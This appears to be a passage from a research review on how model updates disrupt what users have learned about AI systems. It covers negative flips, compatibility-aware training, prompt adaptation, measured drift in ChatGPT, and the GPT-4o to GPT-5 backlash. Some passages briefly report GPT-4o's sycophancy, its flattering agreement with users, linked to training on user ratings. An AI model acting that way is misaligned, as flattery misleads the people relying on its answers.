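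Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a large change, though, and a model trained on only 200 was bound to be unstable. Hatherley cites evidence that smaller changes can also matter. Adding training data can sometimes lower a model's overall accuracy, and training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Two copies of one program can also start to behave differently if two hospitals update them on their own patients. A doctor who works at both might enter the same symptoms and get a different diagnosis at each. Hatherley adds that when an old and a new version give different results for a patient, the new one is not necessarily right.

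Two equally accurate models can respond differently to a practised user. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* describes monkeys that moved a cursor using a decoder, a trained model that turned the activity of a set of neurons into movements. The study reports that after the monkeys had learned to use one fixed decoder, retraining it changed the weights of some neurons, although it still predicted movement about as well overall. The monkeys' performance dropped, but the drop was reversible.

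The reason is that many sets of weights can fit the same data when the inputs overlap. Suppose two neurons nearly always fire at the same rate, and the decoder computes

movement = (first weight × first neuron's rate) + (second weight × second neuron's rate)

Decoders with weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give the same movement when the two neurons have equal rates. But if practice has taught the animal to produce a rate of 3 in the first neuron and 1 in the second, the three decoders give movements of 6, 4 and 2. Something similar could happen to Alice if nearly all of Bob's past messages contained the word "budget". One mail program might rely on his name and another on that word. The two would agree about almost all her old mail but disagree about Bob's first message that mentioned only hockey.

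Controlling a cursor is a motor skill, and the animals didn't need any beliefs about the decoder, so the experiment is only an analogy for mental models. But it shows that an update can disrupt what a user has learned without making the algorithm less accurate.

### Whether users' knowledge might survive

Coarse mental models may still work after an update, which is one reason to doubt the conclusion. Norman's calculator users pressed CLEAR more often than most machines required, but the habit did no harm on any of them. "Click where the map is wrong" is a similar rule for teaching maps. It works with one nearest neighbour and with the decision tree, because both give a clicked point its correct colour, and it fails only with three nearest neighbours. Photographing each object from every side should likewise help with almost any image recognizer.

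This objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it. Coarse rules survive because they depend little on the particular algorithm, but experienced users have usually gone beyond them. The cellist who trained the Wekinator, for instance, chose her examples according to how difficult each distinction was for the software. Which distinctions are easy may depend on the learning algorithm, so with a new one her general method might still work while her judgements about particular strokes became wrong. If so, the most skilled users lose the most from an update, as they did in the payoff calculation.

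People also relearn. Hatherley writes that performance eventually returns to its level before the update, though Bansal and colleagues say only that it stabilises again. Relearning is unusually easy in CAJA. Before the update, a player with a perfect mental model never loses money. After the worst possible update, the player loses 16 cents almost one in every five times they accept a recommendation, and finds out immediately. The doctor with the 98% accurate program sees far fewer errors and learns of each one weeks later, if at all. Hatherley points out that patients bear the risk in the meantime.

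Relearning can also cost more than the update is worth. If the CAJA expert followed the old rule for ten rounds after the update, they would lose 30 cents compared with having no update. Once they had learned the new rule, they would earn an extra 0.2 cents per object and need 150 rounds to recover the loss. If another incompatible update arrived before then, the expert would have been better off with the old Marvin.

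How often a system changes matters as well as how much. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review of research on devices controlled by brain signals, reports that retraining the whole decoder every day disrupts learning. When researchers adapted the decoder only occasionally, users developed skill much as they did with a fixed one. Mathematical models cited in the review suggest that the system and its user can fail to stabilize if they learn at poorly matched speeds.

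In some tasks, users may compensate so quickly that the choice of algorithm hardly matters. *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control With an Intuitive Myoelectric Decoder* describes earlier work by Jiang and colleagues on three algorithms that turned muscle signals into wrist movements. The algorithms differed in accuracy on recorded data but performed about equally well in live use, probably because people saw the movement going wrong and corrected it as it happened. Alice can't do that, because her mail program has already filed a message by the time she notices it is missing. Similarly, a doctor who accepts a wrong prediction may have sent the patient home before discovering the error.

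A more serious objection is that CAJA tested a change in the rule for when an adviser makes mistakes, not a change in a learning algorithm. Players learned when Marvin was wrong, and the update made that knowledge false, but they never gave Marvin examples or corrections. CAJA therefore did not test whether an algorithm change would also invalidate people's knowledge of how to teach a system.

Retraining can make Alice's knowledge of the model's answers and errors out of date, but as long as her program keeps its counting rule, she still knows what a correction does. If the provider replaces naive Bayes with another algorithm, that knowledge may become out of date too. Her corrections may then make the program's answers worse, because she will choose them to suit the old algorithm. The retrained classifiers in the table above kept their learning algorithms, so they too provide evidence only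 about the trained model's answers and errors.

### People who have taught more than one learner

No published study appears to have tested this argument directly. To do so, researchers would have to let people learn to teach one algorithm, replace it without telling them, and measure how well they taught the next. The claim that changing the algorithm invalidates what people know about teaching is therefore an inference from evidence that people acquire such knowledge and from examples of different algorithms responding differently to the same input.

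Several experiments come close to testing what happens when the learner a person is teaching changes. Göpfert and colleagues used two learners and a sensitive measure of teaching skill, but each participant taught only one learner. Mohanty and colleagues switched models without telling participants, but those participants used the face-recognition models without training them.

In a third experiment, from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), every participant taught both an ordinary learner and a teacher-aware one, which took into account that it was being taught, in random order. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better on every measure (p < 0.01). The experiment compared the learners, so it does not show whether teaching one changed how people taught the other.

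In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening (2018) had 24 people without expertise in machine learning train two agents to rescue an injured person in a computer game, with half starting on each agent. Both agents used the same underlying learning algorithm, but one learned from praise and criticism, while the other took directions such as "left" and followed each one for a while. People found the agent that took directions less frustrating and thought it used their input more clearly. But Krening told them what kind of input each agent needed, so nobody had to discover that the old way of teaching had stopped working.

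*Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues) is probably the closest case. In two experiments, with 24 and 30 novices, each person used the arrow keys to guide four agents through a maze. One agent followed each key press for one step, and another followed it for five. A third waited two seconds before taking its step, and the fourth obeyed only 60% of the time. All four took the same input, so someone used to the single-step agent could easily have sent the five-step agent past a turning.

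The researchers varied the order of the agents and checked whether it mattered. In both experiments, it had no significant effect on the number of steps the agents took, the reward they earned or the time people spent training them. It did affect how much advice people gave in the first experiment, where most agents received less in the second half of the session. Srivastava and colleagues put this down to fatigue or loss of interest. (They report a p-value of 0.003 for the effect, but the test statistic printed beside it is far too small to produce one.)

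If habits learned with one agent had badly misled people with the next, the agents they taught later might have done worse. The results show no sign of this, which counts somewhat against the argument. But people were also getting more practice with the maze, which could have offset any harm from old habits. The analysis covered only whether an agent came early or late, not which agent a person had taught just before. Participants also filled in a questionnaire after each agent, so they knew when a new one was starting and had reason to watch how it responded.

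## Whether users notice an update, and what helps them adjust

Participants in the maze experiments were warned when the agent changed. After an unannounced update, users have to notice the change from the system's behaviour, then work out whether it is an improvement.

### Spotting a change

In the face-recognition experiment by Mohanty and colleagues, people did no better than chance at detecting a new model, partly because they often reported changes that had not happened. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not.

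Users can overlook an obvious difference between two models if they don't know which differences to look for. The old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20, and participants could see the number of results for both trials when they compared them. But this number had no significant effect on their answers. They went by how accurate each model had seemed, which also depends on the photograph, and nearly every trial used a different photograph.

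The new model affected people's work even though they could not identify it. They spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the new model and rated it as more accurate. On average, they found 63% of the correct matches in its results, compared with 56% for the old model, but they were no better at avoiding false matches.

Announcing an update helps only in part. In a second study, ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in old photographs, could switch between the old and new models for two weeks. The models were labelled, but the labels didn't explain how they differed. Users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and using both for 19. Their theories about the difference conflicted. Some thought the new model was better at matching features such as eyes and ears, while another thought the old one took more of the face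 into account. One participant believed the new model was faster, although both took the same time.

### When the answers stay the same but the reasons change

An update can also change the explanations a system gives for its answers. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) separated the effect of changed explanations from the effect of changed answers. They had 361 people judge whether mushrooms were poisonous and 806 others predict whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. For each case, an AI model gave a prediction and highlighted the two features that contributed most to it.

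After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update. For the next 15, everyone doing the same task saw the same predictions, but the explanations differed between groups. One group saw the two features the old model would have highlighted, another usually saw about one of them, and a third almost never saw either.

Wang and Yin chose the first 15 cases so that three simple patterns kept recurring, such as a smooth cap and closely spaced gills going with "poisonous". Even so, only 28% of participants could answer all three questions about these patterns before the update. These participants also reacted most to the new explanations.

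The changed explanations had no reliable effect on how often people adopted the model's predictions. They affected how much people said they trusted the model, but only in the loan task, where participants had their own ideas about what should matter. Stated trust rose when the new explanations cited income or credit score instead of the borrower's home state, and fell when home state replaced income or credit score. Among people who had learned the patterns, the rise and the fall were each about half a standard deviation.

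In both tasks, people who thought the explanations had changed more also tended to think the model had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to improve a model, so they take a bigger change as a sign of a bigger improvement. Their evidence is a correlation between two answers in the same questionnaire, but participants never learned which of the model's predictions were right, so they had little else to judge its accuracy by.

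### Judging whether one's own corrections helped

People who have corrected a system themselves have another reason to expect it to improve. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well they can tell whether it has. In the experiment, 280 people trained an agent that moved around a grid, gaining or losing points by collecting coloured balls and losing points by entering lava. Participants watched the agent play, picked out moves they disagreed with and supplied better ones. The program then chose, from a set of already trained agents, the one whose moves most often matched the participant's corrections so far.

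This happened five times. What participants saw after each update depended on their group:

- The control group read a notice of the update, and the new version took over automatically.
- The same-board group watched the old and new versions play on the board they had just corrected.
- The random-board group watched both versions on a board drawn at random.
- The salient-contrast group watched both versions on the board where their scores differed most.

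People in the last three groups then decided whether to keep the new version. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse, and judged their choices by each version's average score on 18 different boards.

When the update had made the agent worse by this standard, the same-board group chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the salient-contrast group (p = 0.0002). When it had made the agent better, the two groups differed little. The salient-contrast group's final agents also scored higher, averaging 9.77 points compared with 8.11 in the control group.

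Solomon and colleagues attribute the same-board group's mistakes to a tendency to assume that feedback helps, but the choice of board may also explain some of them. The program picked each new agent because it agreed with the participant's corrections, many of them made on that very board, so the agent was likely to do unusually well there. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved its average over all 18. So at least 9% of updates helped on the corrected board but did harm overall. Someone who watched such an update on the corrected board and kept it had read the evidence correctly, but the evidence was unrepresentative. Alice would make the same mistake if she checked a correction only on another hockey message from Bob.

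This also explains why people could like the less useful display. Overall satisfaction hardly differed between the groups, but the same-board group agreed more strongly that the display helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55 for the salient-contrast group, p = 0.042). They were right, because replaying the corrected board is the most direct way to show what a correction did, and this group was also best at judging whether the agent had improved on that board. But whether to keep the new version depends on how the agent does on all the other boards.

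The salient-contrast display has a practical weakness. The researchers found the most revealing board by using the game's scoring rule, which was the same for everyone. A system with an exact measure of what its user wanted could calculate which version was better without asking. If it had no such measure, it would have to pick situations where the two versions merely behave differently, and the experiment did not test whether this works as well.

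Showing only one board can also exaggerate a change. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 5 on the last. The average score rises by two-thirds of a point, but the display would show only the loss. The salient-contrast group's results for helpful updates suggest that this did not happen often.

### Why correcting a system can lower trust in it

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review 90 photographs in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had placed the boxes by hand, with mistakes in 18 of the photographs. Over three rounds of 30 photographs, accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%, depending on the condition.

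Some participants corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. The others only marked each result as right or wrong. Those who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less (p < 0.01 for both), and neither difference depended on whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

People who gave feedback were too ready to accept an update in one experiment and less trusting in the other. These findings are compatible because Solomon and colleagues asked whether the new version was better than the old one, while Honeycutt and colleagues asked how good the system was. Someone can believe that a system is improving and still have a low opinion of it. The gridworld participants apparently did, since on average they rated the agent they had trained as less skilled than themselves.

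The experiments differ on whether people noticed a decline. Participants who saw the face detector get worse gave significantly lower ratings of how it had changed than those who saw it stay the same, and making corrections had no significant effect on these ratings. The face-detector participants had much better evidence than the same-board group in the gridworld experiment. They saw 30 new photographs each round, anyone can check a box around a face at a glance, and the number of mistakes rose from three in the first round to nine in the last. The gridworld participants had to judge each update from one board, and the same-board group saw the board most likely to make the update look good.

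Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people lost trust because correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. People have to delete or redraw a wrong box but only glance at a correct one, so the mistakes take up more of their time and attention. They may also have resented having to make the corrections.

Only the people making corrections believed that the system was learning from them, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. This may also have raised their expectations and made further mistakes more disappointing. The corrections were compulsory and had no effect on the later boxes, so the experiment can't show how people feel about a system they choose to correct and that visibly responds, as Alice's mail program does.

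### Penalising new mistakes

Developers can also reduce the amount that users have to notice by training the new model to stay right where the old one was right. Bansal and colleagues proposed doing this by adding a penalty, which they call dissonance, to the usual training objective:

total loss = loss on all examples + λ × loss on the examples the old model got right

The loss measures how badly the new model does on an example, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, while setting it to 1 makes a mistake on an example that the old model got right count twice as much as the same mistake on any other example.

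Suppose that the old model was right about 80 of 100 inputs, and a developer has two candidates to replace it. Candidate A makes 15 mistakes, all on inputs that the old model got right. Candidate B makes 18, but only two of them are new. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the totals are

A: 15 + 15λ

B: 18 + 2λ

Ordinary training selects A. Adding the penalty changes the choice to B when λ is above 3/13 (about 0.23). B is three percentage points less accurate than A, but its compatibility score is 0.98 instead of 0.81.

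Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly users adjust. With the payoffs in Bansal and colleagues' game, a player who still followed the old error rule would earn 0.2 cents per object with A and 2.8 with B, while a player who had learned the new rule would earn 3.4 cents with A and 3.28 with B. Candidate A therefore earns players 2.6 cents less per object while they are adjusting and only 0.12 cents more afterwards. It is the better choice only if players make at least 22 decisions with an up-to-date mental model for each one they make with an outdated model.

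Bansal and colleagues tested the penalty on the data from their retraining comparison. By varying its weight, they could trade performance against compatibility. They could often make updates more compatible with little loss in performance, but very high compatibility led to a larger loss.

The penalty can help preserve the old model's mistakes, even though it does not reward the new model for repeating them. It gives more weight to the examples the old model got right, so the ones it got wrong count for relatively less. If a hospital's old program did well for most patients and badly for a small group, training the new one with a large λ puts relatively less weight on improving results for that group. Like the compatibility score, the penalty treats all of the old model's successes alike.

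### Negative flips in language models

Later researchers usually use the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Some report negative flips as a share of all inputs, and others as a share of the inputs the old model got right, which equals 1 minus the compatibility score. Candidate A above has a negative flip rate of 15% by the first definition and about 19% by the second.

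*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) examines flips in language models adapted to particular tasks. Developers often adapt a general model by leaving it unchanged and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each task. When they replace the general model, they have to retrain the adapters, and the answers change.

The researchers' remedy is to train the new adapter further, with both the old and new versions as teachers. During this training, the adapter predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Training moves its probabilities towards those of the new version if the prediction is right, and towards those of the old version if it is wrong. The developer doesn't have to keep the old version running once training is finished.

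The table gives some of the results, with flips as a percentage of all questions:

| Update | Task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Accuracy after compatible training | Flips | Flips after compatible training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Language understanding | 72.7 | 72.9 | 79.5 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Language understanding | 69.8 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
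| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | School mathematics | 30.0 | 48.2 | 50.7 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | School mathematics | 3.4 | 30.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the first row, overall accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points, but a tenth of all the answers went from right to wrong, and slightly more went from wrong to right. A user who had learned which questions to trust the model with would have had a lot to relearn for almost no benefit.

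Compatible training cut these flips by about 40%, but it also made the model more accurate, and a model that makes fewer mistakes overall will usually make fewer new ones. If flips had fallen only in proportion to total mistakes, they would have dropped from 10.3% to about 7.8%, so the gain in accuracy could account for roughly three-fifths of the reduction. In the second row, flips rose slightly. In the last row, the old model was so poor that learning from it made the new model worse without making it noticeably more compatible.

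Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that when a new model can't give the right answer, it should repeat the old model's wrong one, because users may have learned to cope with it. Someone who knows that Vicki tends to answer "2" to counting questions can discount that answer, but might believe a "3" or "7" from an updated version. The repeated answer is still wrong, though, and repeating it doesn't help people who never noticed the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their method might pass on the old model's biases, which they did not test. They measured only the models' answers, so the benefit to users is inferred from experiments such as the one with Marvin.

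Newer models still have this problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined six updates of openly available models. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

Sheng and Lu wanted to predict such flips while the model is in use, so that a program could send risky questions to a human or back to the old model. The new model's confidence predicted flips best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text often helped. No signal worked best for every task or update, and combining several rarely did better than the best one alone. Some flips also occurred on questions that were not hard for the old model,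 so a user who becomes more careful only with difficult questions will miss them.

Other researchers have tried to prevent flips in particular kinds of update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers image classifiers, where flips are most likely when developers add new categories. Its method is meant to preserve the margin by which the correct category beats the others, so that a small shift doesn't overturn a right answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) covers models that gain the option of declining to answer. Its method sets the threshold for declining to limit how many previously correct answers are lost.

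Both methods depend on the developer planning for compatibility. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines a case without such planning, where a developer replaces a retriever (the component that finds relevant documents) with one that somebody else trained separately. It compares each query's results before and after the replacement.

### Preserving, showing or retraining

A provider can preserve the old behaviour, show users what has changed, or help them relearn the system. Preserving the old behaviour requires the least effort from users, who need not even know about the update, but it takes extra computation and sometimes reduces accuracy. According to *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026), the computation required is rising as models grow, and most methods need the old model for reference, which its owner may be unwilling to share. Sending risky questions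 back to the old model avoids retraining but requires running two models.

Showing users the difference lets them benefit from a better model and reject a worse one, but it takes their time at every update. It also works only if they can recognise good behaviour. Gridworld players knew what each ball was worth, and people can easily spot a face, but a doctor who sees two different predictions for the same patient may not know which to believe.

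Developers can help users adjust by choosing which examples to show them. They can find negative flips by running the old and new versions on any test set with known answers, and the ones most worth showing are in the cases where users rely on the system most. For the doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example, these would be the elderly patients whom the new program gets wrong. This would apply the idea of salient contrast to real updates, though the gridworld experiment is only indirect evidence that it would work.

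Retraining the user allows the developer to install the most accurate model available, but people make more mistakes while they learn. Written descriptions of where the new model fails could shorten that period, but people revise their beliefs about an AI system slowly, and each update starts the process again. Some users are programs, which can't relearn anything. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava et al., 2020) describes a financial company that uses a text-recognition model to read documents and keeps a list of fraudulent names such as "G00gle llc." The list relies on the model reading the zeros as zeros. An update that improved the model's reading of handwriting but made it worse at telling certain characters apart could let these names through. The list is based on someone's knowledge of the old model, and it will stay that way until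 a person notices the failure.

Preserving the old model's correct answers makes most sense where new mistakes would do serious harm and feedback is slow, as in the hospital. Where users can check every answer and easily undo mistakes, they may do better with the most accurate model and a clear notice of what has changed.

None of these methods for training compatible models preserves how a system responds to teaching. They compare the old and new models' answers, so they protect what users know about a trained model's answers and, to some extent, its mistakes. If Alice's provider replaced naive Bayes with another algorithm, it could train the new program to file all her existing mail exactly as before. The compatibility score would be a perfect 1, but her next correction could still have an effect she didn't expect. To detect this, a developer would have to give both programs the same correction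 and compare what changed in each.

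## When a provider replaces the language model people are used to

Alice can correct her mail program and watch what it does, but most people who use a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, never train it. A correction typed into a conversation affects the replies that follow but doesn't change the trained model. Ratings are a partial exception. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train one version of GPT-4o. But one person's rating is combined with everyone else's and can affect only a later version, so that person learns nothing from it about how the learner responds.

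People learn how a trained model responds to wording. They may discover that it writes better when they give it an example to imitate, or that it rambles unless they set a limit. What they learned may no longer hold after the provider updates the model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, all under the same name. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI wrote of an August 2024 update that it would have liked to tell users exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem.

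### What changing one's prompts is worth

A prompt is a user's written request to a model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much people gain by adapting their prompts to a better model. Each participant saw one of 15 pictures and tried to reproduce it by describing it to an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to send at least ten prompts, and the top fifth of participants earned a bonus that tripled their pay.

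The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 first rewrote every prompt. Participants didn't know which version they were using, or that their prompts might be rewritten. The analysis covered 1,893 people. For every prompt, the researchers generated ten images and averaged their similarity to the target, as measured by a neural network that compares images by content and appearance.

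People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. To find out how much of this came from the model, the researchers replayed each group's prompts on the other group's model. If Q(model, prompts) is the average similarity, then

total gain = [Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)] + [Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)]

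where the old prompts are those people wrote for DALL-E 2 and the new ones those they wrote for DALL-E 3. The first bracket is the gain from changing only the model. It came to 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The second is the gain from changing the prompts, and made up the other 49% or so. That split is only rough, because the p-value for the second part (0.024) implies a range from about 0.001 to 0.015.

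The DALL-E 3 group's prompts worked no better on DALL-E 2 than the prompts written for DALL-E 2. So the group had found wording that the newer model could use, and had not just become better at describing pictures. Their prompts were 24% longer on average, the gap grew over the session, and they more often refined an earlier prompt.

People can therefore adjust to a model without knowing which one they have. The task made this easy, because the target stayed on screen and people could compare each picture they generated with it. But each person used only one model, so nobody experienced a switch, and the DALL-E 3 group had no habits from DALL-E 2 to unlearn.

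The old prompts also worked better on the new model than on the old one. On average, a DALL-E 2 user who never noticed the upgrade would still have gotten half of the benefit, whereas the CAJA players did worse after their incompatible update.

GPT-4's automatic rewriting of users' prompts cut the gain from DALL-E 3 by 58%. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which is unhelpful when the goal is to copy a particular picture. The rewriting may also have made the model harder to learn, because a user who changes one word and gets a different picture can't tell whether the word or the rewriting caused the difference.

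*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines the chat records of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. How they phrased requests had settled by the end of their time with GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4 it began to vary again, about as much as a typical newcomer's. They seem to have explored the new model despite their experience with the old one. However, they had chosen to try GPT-4 and knew when they were using it. People whose provider replaces a model without telling them have no such reason to explore.

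### The same service, months apart

The best-known evidence that a service can change under its users comes from two models that are now long out of date. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decide whether a number was prime. Many users had learned to add an instruction to think step by step, and the researchers tested the models with and without it:

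| Model and version | Correct without the instruction | Correct with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% |

In June, GPT-4 ignored the instruction and usually replied with just "yes" or "no". Someone who had learned to use the instruction with GPT-4 in March would have found it useless three months later. By then it had started to work on GPT-3.5, but users who had tried it there in March and given up would have had no reason to try again.

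Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability, since a model may still be able to do something that it no longer does in response to a particular prompt. They also found a flaw in the first version of the paper, which had tested the models only on prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite", whatever the number, so neither was really checking whether it was prime.

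The figures in the table come from a revised version of the paper that used equal numbers of primes and composites. A constant answer would therefore score only 50%, which partly answers the objection. But Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, whereas about two-thirds of composites in the range that Chen and colleagues used are even or end in 5. The March version could recognise these easy cases, which accounts for some of its 84%. The drop is real for that mixture of numbers, but it doesn't show that the March version could work out the hard cases.

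The distinction between behaviour and capability is clearer in the programming results. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran unedited and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When the researchers removed the marks, the share rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version. The model had become better at programming, but any software that ran its answers directly would have broken.

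So Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what the evidence shows about the model. But as they acknowledge, this is little comfort to someone whose prompts have stopped working. A change in the model's behaviour is enough to make a user's predictions wrong.

Sending identical prompts to both versions also shows only the effect on a user who doesn't change their prompts, which corresponds to the first bracket in Jahani and colleagues' formula. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) raises this as a general problem with tests of language models, which mostly use fixed prompts although people adapt theirs.

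More recent models change too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, reports that behaviour changed dramatically between tests in mid-August and early October, even through the same interface. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that none of the earlier studies it reviews, including Chen and colleagues', gives the resolution of its measurements, so it is less certain how small a change such studies could detect.

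Like the financial company's list of fraudulent names, prompts stored in software can outlast the model they were written for. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines how open-source projects responded when a provider withdrew the model they used. Most developers moved to another model from the same provider. Only 8% of the recorded changes modified prompts, and 4.5% mentioned a set of tests for the new model. Projects did not become better prepared with experience. Among 85 that had a model withdrawn more than once, 73% of the changes came after the old model had shut down, both the first time and later. Without tests, developers are unlikely to notice negative flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also found these flips in newer versions of models that judge search results.

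### GPT-4o and GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users and removed GPT-4o for most of them. Gizmodo's *It Took Just 24 Hours of Complaints* describes people on Reddit complaining that the change had broken their workflows. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for paying users. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people "depended on in their workflows".

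News reports disagreed about what had upset people. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) reported that users had lost models they treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners, and that developers were unhappy with the new model's performance. A week later, Fortune (2025) attributed the outcry to GPT-5's colder personality, not broken features.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, which came from only 381 accounts. About 13% of the posts expressed dependence on GPT-4o for work and 27% expressed emotional attachment to it. These figures include the 6% that expressed both. Attachment was more common, but people who missed a companion may have been more likely to use that hashtag than people whose prompts had stopped working.

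The complaints about work are the ones that bear on mental models. Lai describes people who had learned GPT-4o's quirks, developed elaborate prompts and built their procedures around its output. They had spent time acquiring this knowledge, and the replacement made it worthless. But many also found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable, which would be a disadvantage even for someone who had never used GPT-4o. The posts can't show how much of the trouble would have gone away once people learned to prompt the new model. To find out, researchers would have to replay the old prompts on both models and then give the same users time to adapt, which would combine Jahani and colleagues' method with a real switch.

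Losing a companion is different from losing the ability to predict a chatbot's replies. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". A person could predict every reply GPT-5 would give and still feel that Rui was gone. The two complaints overlap a little, since another user compared the switch to "meeting a new person", and getting to know someone includes learning how they respond.

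Some of the early complaints had a technical cause. GPT-5 automatically chose which model should handle each request, and this switching failed for part of the first day. Altman wrote that the failure made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Even when automatic switching works, it can make it harder for users to learn how the system behaves, because two similar requests may go to different models. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

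Users who found the new model less warm had noticed a real change in at least one respect. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree, and notes that this fits what users had been saying. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that GPT-4o's successors had lost empathy and concluded that empathy was not what had changed.

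OpenAI (2026) later gave two reasons for restoring GPT-4o: some paying users had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and they had preferred the old one's warmth. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Demand may have been higher, since only paying users had been promised the option. Willison records that Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and users got 15 days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another backlash from users, again partly about the model's personality. OpenAI has since given more notice for some models, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

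### When users report that a model has changed

Users often complain after a release that performance has declined. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compares Reddit posts from before and after several launches. After GPT-5 appeared, the share of posts that described declining performance rose by 9.3 percentage points. After the launch of GPT-4o, which people later campaigned to keep, the share of posts about a gap between expectations and results rose by 19.4 points.

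People can also become harder to please while a model stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of English-language votes for "both are bad" rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. The study attributes this to rising standards, though visitors may also have started asking harder questions. Either would make a regular user think a model was getting worse.

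Expectations can have a similar effect within a single session. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six language models. An introductory page described the model accurately, presented it as a more capable model from the same family, or presented it as a less capable one. Participants then used the model to reproduce a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

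Before starting, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those whose model had been undersold rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still there. The quality of the work depended on the model's real capability, and the description made no significant difference to it. The description did affect how people wrote their prompts. In the acronym task, people with undersold models discussed ideas with the model more, while people with oversold ones sent more messages and kept them shorter.

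Morabito and colleagues also examined why ratings changed during the session. Whether the model had met expectations predicted the change (standardised coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and ease of use, and 0.50 for intelligence), as did growth in the participant's confidence (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of the participant's work did not predict it (−0.01 and 0.11).

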